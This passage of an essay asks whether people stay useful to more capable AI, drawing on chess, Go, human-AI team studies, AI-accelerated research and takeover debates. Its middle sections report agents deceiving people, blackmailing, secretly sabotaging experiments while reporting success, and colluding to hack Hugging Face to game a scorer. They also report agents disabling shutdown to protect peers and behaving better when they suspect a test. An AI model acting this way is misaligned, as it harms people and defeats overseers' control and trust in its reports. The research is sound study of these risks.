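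The correspondence player Arno Nickel is an even more lopsided case. One of Hydra's designers estimated its strength at over 3,000 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use to predict results. Nickel's rating in ordinary play never rose above 2128. With a gap of 872 points, the weaker player should score

1 / (1 + 10^(872/400)) ≈ 0.007,

or less than one point in a hundred games. But in a correspondence match that lasted many months, with ordinary chess programs to consult, Nickel won two games against Hydra and drew a third. His programs and the slow pace deserve some of the credit. Still, he seems to have added a good deal to programs that could have crushed him.

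People like Nickel mostly managed the programs. They decided which program to trust when two disagreed, and chose which moves the programs should examine for longer. They also steered games towards blocked positions that the programs of the time misjudged.

Better programs gradually made this unnecessary. At a freestyle event in 2014, human-computer teams still finished ahead of unaided programs, by 53.5 points to 42. In December 2017, Google's AI company DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself and beaten Stockfish, one of the strongest programs. Stockfish later adopted a neural network too, which gave it more of the judgement people used to supply.

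Nobody ran the controlled experiment that would show when the human contribution reached zero. In correspondence chess, players may still consult programs and take days over a move, and nearly every game at the top now ends in a draw. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, these results suggest that the top players are playing almost perfectly and that a person has hardly anything left to add.

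Computers had overtaken the best human chess players by 1997, or at the latest by 2006, when a program on commercially available hardware beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik. If the 2014 result is a fair guide, people could therefore still improve a computer's play eight to seventeen years after computers overtook them.

### Go without human games

People helped DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo by giving it examples. It first learned to imitate the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one.

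In October 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, starting from the rules and random moves. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. After 21 days, it reached the level of AlphaGo Master, a stronger successor to that version, and by day 40 it had overtaken all earlier ones.

DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games for comparison. That network was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within about a day. So human games would have helped a lot if someone needed a Go program in a few hours, but not if they could wait a week.

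Go suits this kind of learning because its rules determine who has won. A program can play millions of games against itself and learn from every result without human judgment. People still designed AlphaGo Zero's network, built its chips and decided that it should play Go. Most kinds of work have no rule that determines whether the result is good, so machines may depend on human examples and judgments for longer.

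Even at Go, people still had some value as opponents. In 2023, the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program by slowly encircling its stones. Researchers had found this tactic by training another program to look for weaknesses, but Pelrine used it without a computer's help during the games.

### When the weaker partner decides

Most jobs are less well defined than board games. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. Some tested doctors, and others tested students or people paid to do small online tasks.

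To compare such different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The human-AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two partners working alone (g = −0.23).

The result depended heavily on which partner was better. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both of them (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI by itself (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks:

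| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together | What people add to the AI | What the AI adds to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | −4 points | +14 points |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | +17 points | +9 points |

People who are good at a task may also be able to tell when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. Those who are bad at it may lack this judgment and so overrule the AI when it is right.

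In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision. An AI that made the final decision on hotel reviews could have scored at least 73% by ignoring its partner, so the four points were lost because people could overrule a better judge. This makes the result weaker evidence than it may seem that people become a burden once an AI overtakes them. In such cases, people's advice might help an AI only a little, but it needn't make the AI's decisions worse.

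The experiments also barely tested dividing labour by comparative advantage, since only three assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance. Those teams did slightly better than either partner alone, but the sample was too small to rule out a loss. Human-AI teams also showed a small gain on tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images (g = 0.19), though this might be due to chance. They showed a clear loss on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27).

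Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. By 26 October 2026, they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results where experimenters had also tested the AI alone, teams did worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35).

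The drop from −0.23 to −0.35 doesn't clearly show that people are falling further behind. The margins of error overlap, the −0.35 shrinks to −0.20 without the most unusual experiments, and the tasks and participants were different. Choosing the better partner after the fact also makes the comparison slightly unfair to teams, since whichever partner scored higher may have been lucky. The safer conclusion is that adding a person to a good AI system often fails to improve it, and that newer AI hasn't changed this.

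Teams that divided the work did better in the new data, whether compared with people alone or with the better partner. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that they can't tell whether dividing the work caused the improvement.

To produce the update, AI agents searched the literature, read the papers and extracted the numbers. People wrote the rules for which studies to include, checked 30 papers at each stage and took responsibility for the conclusions. The researchers acknowledge that their checks were small and that the agents may have made errors nobody noticed.

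### Research with fewer researchers

AI companies increasingly divide their own research in a similar way. They have published some of the most direct evidence about how much help the strongest systems still need, though most of the figures describe their own products and outsiders can't check them.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By OpenAI's own measurements, AI agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday by mid-August. But people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person 4–8 hours. Agents did very little high-level planning, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

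An intervention doesn't prove that the agent needed help. The researcher might have corrected a mistake that the agent was about to fix, or changed their mind about what they wanted. To find out how much the help improved the results, OpenAI would have to let agents attempt the same tasks alone, as chess programs did in freestyle tournaments.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, measures how much of its research falls into each of six levels of AI involvement, from none to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February 2026. At this level, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work at the highest level, where an AI would find a problem, solve it and deploy the solution without human involvement. These figures are also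 self-reported, and they measure who does the work, not how good it is.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports a less favorable outside test, in which agents received the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, and researchers may prefer their own way of answering a question. Even so, the result fits the other evidence that agents are better at carrying out research than at judging it.

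Agents have improved fastest where the answer is easy to check, as in Go. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which an AI gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later.

### The slowest step

As agents do more of the work, the parts left to people take up a larger share of the total time. Suppose a project takes people 100 days, including 20 days of decisions and reviews that only they can do. If agents do the rest ten times as fast, the project takes 28 days. Doubling the agents' speed again saves four more days, whereas halving the time people need saves ten.

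Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law. If a share a of the work becomes s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s).

In this example, the project can become at most five times as fast while people need their 20 days. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic has run into this kind of limit because Claude now writes code faster than people can review it.

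Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports another Anthropic finding, that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If all that waiting held up the work, removing it would make a session five times as fast. Some of it probably doesn't delay anything, since an agent may be waiting for someone who has gone home or already has what they need.

While only people can review the code, an extra hour of a good reviewer's time may be worth more than another thousand agents. This also gives companies a reason to replace reviewers, since a company that found a way to do without them would gain far more than one that automated a task that wasn't holding up other work. Human judgement will stop complementing the agents' work once the agents can supply that judgement themselves.

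The best outside evidence on the combined effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining company data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

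Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls, guessing that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR considered this very weak evidence. Even if the staff were right about their own tasks, Amdahl's law could explain much of the difference, because a company that did 55% of its work 12 times as fast would only double its overall pace.

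Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mainly used AI as an assistant, but METR also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of the findings. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

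AI research in 2026 therefore looks somewhat like freestyle chess in 2005, with machines doing most of the calculation and people managing them. We can't tell from the comparison how long this will last. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

Chess players and their programs had the same goal, to win, but people at an AI company also decide what the research is for. Agents that work for the company need to know what people decided to do a good job. An AI pursuing its own goal would have no use for those decisions, even if it still wanted people's opinions about which experiment was likely to work.

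### Institutions that run without people

People could also stop being useful to companies and governments. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could lose its influence this way even if no AI ever tried to seize power.

Their argument starts from the observation that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Culture spreads through people who choose what to read, repeat and believe. People therefore have some control through votes and purchases, and more because they can strike, emigrate or refuse to carry out orders.

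If AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in most of these roles, institutions can ignore people's wishes and still function. Each replacement may look sensible to whoever makes it, because a company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that keeps slow human officials may fall behind its rivals. Changes in one area also weaken people's position in others. For example, companies that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to lobby for laws that suit them, and AI-made media can make those laws popular.

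Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent, because people would have lost the means to reverse it. The value of cooperating with people falls one institution at a time, and nobody has to compare victory with defeat, as they would in the earlier inequality about attacking.

There is a good objection to the claim that humanity as a whole must lose control. Somebody will own the AI systems, and if the systems do what their owners want, people are still in control. People could also use AI advisers to warn them that they were losing influence. But this helps only people who own something, and a warning isn't enough if each company or country would lose by acting on it alone. The slow pace gives voters time to respond, provided they do so while institutions still need them.

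### The curse of not needing taxpayers

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares advanced AI to oil. The governments of some countries rich in oil or minerals neglect their citizens because their income comes from those resources rather than from a productive population. Political scientists call this the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect that governments and companies that get their income from AI will likewise have less incentive to invest in people.

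They expect companies to replace staff first by hiring fewer beginners and later by automating the jobs above them. Business Today reports that junior technical hiring at Anthropic has dropped from 27% to 9%. This fits the prediction, but it comes from one unusual company.

Suppose schooling a child costs a government 10 and later adds 50 to the economy, of which the government collects 30% in tax. It gets back 15, so schooling pays even if the rulers care only about revenue. If machines take over most of what the child would have done, schooling might add only 20, and the government would get back 6. The rulers would then have no financial reason to provide it, unless AI tutors cut the cost of schooling below 6.

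A ruler who discovers an oilfield still gets back 15 for every 10 spent on schools, so if oil harms citizens, it must do so in other ways. Rulers may no longer have to bargain with taxpayers, they can afford more police, and holding on to office becomes more valuable. AI could have all these effects and also reduce what schooling adds, so the comparison with oil may be too optimistic in this respect.

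The evidence that oil harms citizens is mixed. Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, found that among 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over much longer periods, some from before they found oil, and saw no such effect. Something in a country's earlier history might explain why it has both oil and a dictator.

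In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross offered a way to reconcile these findings. They argued that oil became an obstacle to democracy only after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took over profits that had gone to foreign companies. If they are right, who collects the income from a valuable resource matters more than whether a country has one, and the same may be true of AI.

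### Norway and Qatar

Norway is the usual counterexample to the resource curse. It found large oil reserves in 1969 and now has the world's biggest sovereign wealth fund, generous public services and a secure democracy. But Norwegian men had been able to vote since 1898 and women since 1913, so when the oil money came, voters could already dismiss a government that wasted it.

Norway is encouraging evidence that good institutions can survive a windfall. But it can't show whether they would survive if people were no longer needed, because most Norwegians still work outside the oil industry and pay taxes. Public pensions can't show this either. Rich democracies spend roughly 8% of their national income on pensions for people who mostly no longer work, but those pensioners vote alongside workers who are their children and who expect pensions of their own.

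The oil states of the Persian Gulf are a closer test of whether governments look after only those they need. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of Qatar's population and do most of its work. The economy would stop without them, yet they have few rights and the government can deport them. Citizens do much less of the work but receive free schooling, health care and well-paid government jobs.

If usefulness brought good treatment, we would expect the opposite. Part of the explanation is that foreign workers are useful as a group but easy to replace individually, so no single worker has much bargaining power. Citizens also have family ties to the rulers and a recognised claim on the country's wealth. But they have less political power than Norwegians and depend on the rulers' goodwill.

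Fear may help maintain that goodwill. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia's King Abdullah announced about $130 billion of extra spending on housing, wages and benefits. He had reason to worry about what unhappy citizens might do, even though he had no sudden need for more workers.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that European elites gave more people the vote in the nineteenth century to prevent revolution. If they are right, people who lost their economic value could still keep their rights for as long as they remained hard to suppress.

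So far, rulers have always needed some people to suppress others. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 demonstrators marched through Leipzig in East Germany, and the security forces gathered to stop them did not open fire. Governments funded by oil still need soldiers and police. A government with machines to enforce its orders would no longer depend on anyone's willingness to carry them out, so even the worst-run oil states may be a poor guide to how it would treat its people.

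## How do today's AI agents treat people and other agents?

AI agents already do long tasks in which people and other agents can help them or get in their way. These agents are language models that can run programs, browse the web and send messages until they finish a task or give up. Users give an agent its goal, so when it deceives or ignores someone, the task is the first place to look for a reason. Researchers have a good deal of evidence from tests and accidents about what these agents do, but much less about why they do it.

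### From eyesight to approval

In March 2023, OpenAI described how the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, had tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. GPT-4 needed the answer to a CAPTCHA, an image puzzle that websites use to keep out software. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. When the worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said it was a person with poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. Researchers gave GPT-4 hints and operated the web browser for it.

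The worker was useful because GPT-4 couldn't read the puzzle itself. Many later models can interpret images, so an agent now has less reason to hire somebody to look at them. But people also control things that an agent may want, and being able to interpret images doesn't get the agent their approval.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered a much more serious case in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had given agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the open internet and the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. An agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It needed approval from a maintainer, someone who decides which changes the project accepts. The agent researched the maintainers, invented several people and used them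 to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

Nobody had told the agent either to deceive people or not to. AISI thinks the agent was trying to finish its task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led agents to believe that they couldn't succeed within the limits of the exercise, but in others they behaved this way even though they had the instructions they needed. AISI doesn't know how well the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

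AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs. They occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 1 of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts are weaker evidence of a difference between the models than they seem, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it left behind.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case outside tests. An agent offered code to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. After a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to force them to accept it.

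In both cases, the maintainer was useful to the agent while approval seemed possible, and an obstacle after refusing. A more skilled programmer would still have needed approval, although it might have been easier to get honestly. An agent can do without the maintainer only if it finds a way to reach its goal without anyone's consent.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is the best-known experiment on how AI agents treat people who obstruct their goals. It tested 16 models from several companies as email assistants at a fictional firm. In one scenario, the model learned from the firm's emails that a manager was about to shut it down and was having an affair. DeepLearning.AI's *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives* explains that Anthropic's researchers also discouraged the models from discussing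 the threat with colleagues and gave them an opportunity to achieve their goals by misbehaving.

Many of the models threatened to expose the affair. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. According to The Decoder, the 96% for Claude comes from a text-only version of the test. In a more extreme scenario, models could cancel an emergency alert and leave an executive to die.

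We can't infer from these figures how often models would blackmail anyone at a real company. The researchers had closed off most of the alternatives, which made blackmail unusually valuable by comparison. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the manager far more often when it wrote that the situation seemed real (about 55% of those runs) than when it wrote that it was probably in a test (under 7%).

Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing bad behaviour in the original blackmail tests. Lynch and colleagues searched for new kinds of failure in their 2026 follow-up. In one scenario, an AI research assistant has objected to an experiment because it would remove a model's ability to say that it withdraws consent. The project leader has overruled the assistant and restricted where it can post. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models.

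Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one, it reasoned that cancelling the experiment would alert the team, who would probably restart it, so it secretly made the experiment ineffective and reported success. It disclosed the change only when the leader asked direct questions. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised action in one run, and the other ten models never did so in 200 runs. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, stopped or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, but told the team.

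The leader was an obstacle to Gemini, but not to its assigned task of running the experiment. Gemini acted on its own objection, or at least one the scenario had attributed to it. So knowing an agent's assigned task isn't always enough to predict whom it will treat as an obstacle.

An agent can treat the same people differently from one run to the next, as another of the scenarios shows. A fictional founder who is closing his company asks GPT-5.5 to send investors misleading notices about how much money is left. In one run, it sent the notices and later removed a record of a suspicious payment to the founder. In another, it sent the notices, found stronger evidence of fraud, and then warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop.

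### Twelve hundred colleagues

Agents can also use one another. In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some found a way to communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days. Around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

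The trouble usually began with an impossible task. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets unintentionally can't be broken into in the way the exercise requires. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, found one another and began to divide the work. One agent wrote that they should delegate instead of owning everything, and while active it sent about a tenth of all assignments. Others took on specialised jobs and developed rules for sharing tools. METR thinks the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, however long it ran.

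Some of their experiments were likely to ruin the task of whichever agent ran them. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes put heavy pressure on them to volunteer. One recruiter told an agent that it had already spoiled its chances, so helping would not lower its score and could save hundreds of others.

This is a harsh version of comparative advantage, in which the best agent for a dangerous experiment was the one with the least to lose, whatever its skills. Ricardo's trading partners both gain, but these volunteers seem to have gained nothing for their own tasks. METR found that agents were generally inclined to help their peers. The agents may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions, since one researcher noted that their training had rewarded collaboration in certain cases.

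The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, because they thought it would check whether they had reached their answers honestly. Within hours they had worked out answers that would have earned them full marks, but they then spent days trying to deceive the check they expected. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so the agents broke into another company's systems for information that was useless to them.

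People hardly appear in this reasoning. In the cases METR saw, agents that planned to falsify their records wanted to fool the scorer and gave no sign of wanting to fool a human reader. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, yet over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined it. METR's account on LessWrong describes one agent that judged another agent's activity malicious and refused to take part.

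METR's findings are somewhat uncertain. Its three investigators had too many transcripts to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which made mistakes. The investigators also couldn't run the unreleased OpenAI model that powered about 95% of the agents involved.

### Protecting a colleague at the task's expense

The agents in the Hugging Face attack helped their peers cheat on similar tasks, so cooperation had an obvious use. But models sometimes protect each other even when it doesn't help with their task. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave models work that could lead to another model's shutdown. All the models they tested, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes tried to protect themselves or the other model by introducing deliberate errors, disabling shutdown processes or copying the other model elsewhere.

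Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the prompts never mentioned protecting anyone (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026). The models learned about their relationship with the other model from documents they found during the task. Some graded it honestly when they thought people were watching, but tampered with its scores when they thought nobody was.

The other model's survival did not help with the assigned task. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* repeated the study's main experiments with five models and confirmed that they sometimes protected peers, especially ones they had worked well with. It then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who might lose their job, and found no significant difference. The models may therefore have protected their peers because they had learned from human writing that decent people don't get a colleague sacked, rather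 than out of loyalty to other AI systems. The result doesn't prove that they treat people and AI systems equally, since the experiment could have missed a small difference.

### When the official route is blocked

Dramatic scenarios don't establish how agents behave in ordinary work. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) built seven realistic office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, an agent must keep a cloud service within its budget and could take another team's credits without the finance department's approval. They ran ten models through eight versions of every task, three times each.

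The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it, while two Gemini models took it in about 17% of their runs and accounted for two-thirds of all cases. The published differences between versions imply the following counts, each out of 210 runs.

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut, official route works | 4 |
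| The same, but success is described as critical | 4 |
| Rules are vague | 14 |
| Rules allow the shortcut, and it is useful | 17 |
| Rules allow the shortcut, but it is useless | 1 |
| Rules forbid the shortcut, official route is blocked | 37 |

Blocking the official route made the agents nine times as likely to break the rules, but telling them that success was critical made no difference. This fits the definition of instrumental value as a difference between two best plans. Another team's credits add little if an agent can finish the job properly, but they may be worth as much as the whole task if it can't. The contrast between the useful and useless shortcuts, 17 runs against 1, is also good evidence that usefulness affected what the agents did.

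In most cases where Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues could confirm a deliberate shortcut, the agent had tried the official route first. But agents didn't always take a shortcut when the official route failed. When safe savings left the budget 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took another team's credits, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

The hacking incidents also involved tasks that were impossible or that the agents believed were impossible. A more capable agent should get stuck less often on the same task, which would give it less reason to treat people badly. But users tend to give more capable agents harder tasks, and these agents can also find shortcuts that weaker ones would miss.

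### Does misconduct grow with capability?

He et al. (2025) built InstrumentalEval to test whether reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its 76 scenarios cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to share people's aims and other deception. Another AI model judges whether each answer shows reasoning towards an instrumental goal. The test measures what a model writes about a scenario, which may differ from what it would do with real tools.

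*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the test to follow a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. After the model had learned from example answers, 25% of its responses showed instrumental reasoning. The figure rose to 38% after training on preferred answers and 46% early in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, then fell to 12% by the end.

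The peak is doubtful because the figure was 34% at the previous measurement and a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at the peak. The later fall from 25% to 12% is clearer, but it may partly reflect answers that moved just below the cut-off, since the average score for instrumental reasoning fell only from 0.30 to 0.22. As an explanation for the fall, Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct mathematics or code give a model little direct reason to seek resources or protect itself.

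Instrumental reasoning scores also fell during training in a version of the model with more than four times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), but they were higher than the small model's at both the beginning and the end. In the peer-protection replication, larger models from another family tended to protect their peers less, though the decline was uneven.

Comparisons between successive versions of commercial models are also mixed. In Lynch and colleagues' research scenario, GPT-5.5 interfered with the experiment somewhat more often than GPT-5.4, but Claude Opus 4.8 did so less often than Opus 4.5. The table shows these results alongside those for OLMo-3.

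| Conduct measured | Smaller or earlier model | Larger or later model |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental reasoning, OLMo-3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, fully trained | 12% | 22% |
| Instrumental reasoning, OLMo-3-7B after learning from examples and fully trained | 25% | 12% |
| Interfering with the research project, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.8 | 40% | 25% |
| Interfering with the research project, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 25% | 35% |

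The rows measure different things. The figures for the research project also come from only 20 runs per model, so differences of a few runs could easily be chance. Claude's results were uneven between those two versions, with 65% for Opus 4.6 and 10% for Opus 4.7. METR has documented 44 real cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That count alone doesn't show whether agents are behaving worse, because companies now run far more agents than they used to and researchers look harder for misconduct.

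Even a clear rise in misconduct wouldn't show that more capable models are more willing to misbehave, because some kinds of misconduct, such as hacking, also take skill. Suppose a weaker and a stronger model each try to break into an outside computer in 40% of runs, and the weaker one succeeds in 10% of its attempts and the stronger one in 75%. A test that counted only successes would give them scores of 4% and 30%. The stronger model would be a greater threat to the computer's owner, but it would be no more willing to break in. Researchers therefore need to count attempts as well as successes.

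Differences in training create a similar problem. If a newer Claude model blackmails fewer people in a test that Anthropic has worked on, that work may explain the improvement, which may not carry over to untested situations. An agent whose training rewarded teamwork may join a group's attack more readily than an equally capable agent whose training didn't.

A model's behaviour in tests also depends on the prompt and scenario. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite studies in which models often sabotaged their own shutdown while doing simple maths. A later analysis attributed much of this to ambiguous instructions about whether to finish the task or allow the shutdown. Lynch and colleagues adjusted their research scenario mainly by testing it on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn against ranking models by the results, because a model that rarely misbehaved might behave worse in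 a version adjusted by testing it on that model.

Models may also behave differently if they suspect a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the research scenario might be a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more often than any other model. It hid its interference in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so its suspicions explain little of its behaviour there. But Claude Opus 4 behaved much better in the blackmail scenario when it suspected a test. If more capable models get better at recognising tests, their scores could improve without any change in how they would treat people outside tests.

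## What could protect people whom a powerful agent does not need?

Nate Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, thinks people would be safe with a powerful AI if it enjoyed having them around more than anything it could make from them. Most of the horses left in rich countries are there for a similar reason, because somebody likes having them. Soares doubts that anyone knows how to build such an AI. He thinks getting a very capable AI to care about people even slightly would be almost as hard as solving the whole problem of giving it the right values.

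### The price of sparing everyone

Soares wrote the essay to explain why an AI that cared nothing for people would kill them. It would want their resources, and people who had built one superintelligence might build another. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied in a comment on the essay that Soares should have examined the assumption that the AI would care nothing for people, because very little concern would be enough to save them.

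Christiano guessed that killing everyone could increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. Most of this gain would come from building industry as fast as possible, which would wreck the climate and kill many people as a side effect. He thought that keeping the Earth habitable might slow the AI down by about a month. If the AI expected to use its resources for ten billion years, a month's delay would lose it about one part in 120 billion. By the reasoning of Theorem 3, it would accept the delay if it valued a living humanity more than what it would lose.

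Christiano expects an AI's preferences to be messy, as people's are, so he would be surprised if none of them favoured the civilisation that built it. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, and he pointed out that people would spend far more than that on things such as helping aliens or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

The risk that people might create a rival superintelligence gives a very powerful AI little reason to kill them, because it could watch them instead. One commenter estimated that several superintelligent guards for each person would use few resources compared with the person's body.

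Christiano still thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. He was more worried about AIs fighting each other, about weak AIs that could win only by killing or threatening people, and about AIs that had goals incompatible with human survival. In a fight between AIs, even a short delay could be decisive. If two rivals double their factories every month and one pauses for a month to protect the climate, it ends up half the size of the other and could lose the war. The same pause would make almost no difference to an AI whose position was secure.

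An AI's slight concern for people therefore protects them better as the AI acquires more resources and becomes more powerful relative to its rivals. However, these figures are all guesses, and they only estimate how much an AI would give up by sparing people, which leaves open whether it would be willing to do so.

### A better-liked version of us

Soares agreed that an AI might well care a little about something like humans. But he didn't count being replaced by an improved copy as survival. He compared such an AI to people who set out to preserve nature and end up redesigning it so that wild animals no longer suffer.

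The two continued the argument under another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Christiano said that people enjoy looking at cows but also care a little about what the actual cows want. Soares replied that he might spend $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understood friendship.

His objection doesn't depend on how much the AI cares. Suppose the AI gives beings like us a weight of w, and an altered person takes the same resources to keep as an ordinary one but pleases the AI ten times as much. The AI gets w from the ordinary person and 10w from the altered one, so it prefers the altered one whether w is small or large. More concern of this kind would lead it to make more altered people.

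An AI that likes people can still replace them if it finds a substitute, just as it can replace human workers. A weak AI has to make do with the people who exist, but a stronger one could make something it likes better. One commenter speculated that an AI trained on internet text might prefer minds that were better than ours at producing such text.

Christiano answered that kindness normally includes asking, and that if you try to help some creatures and they hate what you are doing, you try something else. Soares worried that even an AI that asked could do harm, because people might agree to each of a series of changes and end up as something they would have rejected at the start. He gave the example of teenagers who gain the power to commit themselves permanently to a silly philosophy. But as another commenter said, an AI afraid of harming people this way could leave them alone.

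I think Christiano is right that respecting what people want is a much easier target than working out what would be ideal for them. But the respect has to be for people who already exist, and a little goodwill towards humanity in general doesn't guarantee that. His argument from messy preferences also allows for harmful ones, since an AI with a trillion different preferences might have one for protecting the weak and another for watching its enemies suffer. Christiano accepted that an AI might want something for people that they didn't want for themselves. He disputed only the claim that it would care so little either way that it would kill them for their atoms.

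The exchange moved Soares somewhat towards expecting that an AI with badly chosen goals would keep people alive and change them to suit itself.

### Can kindness outlast its usefulness?

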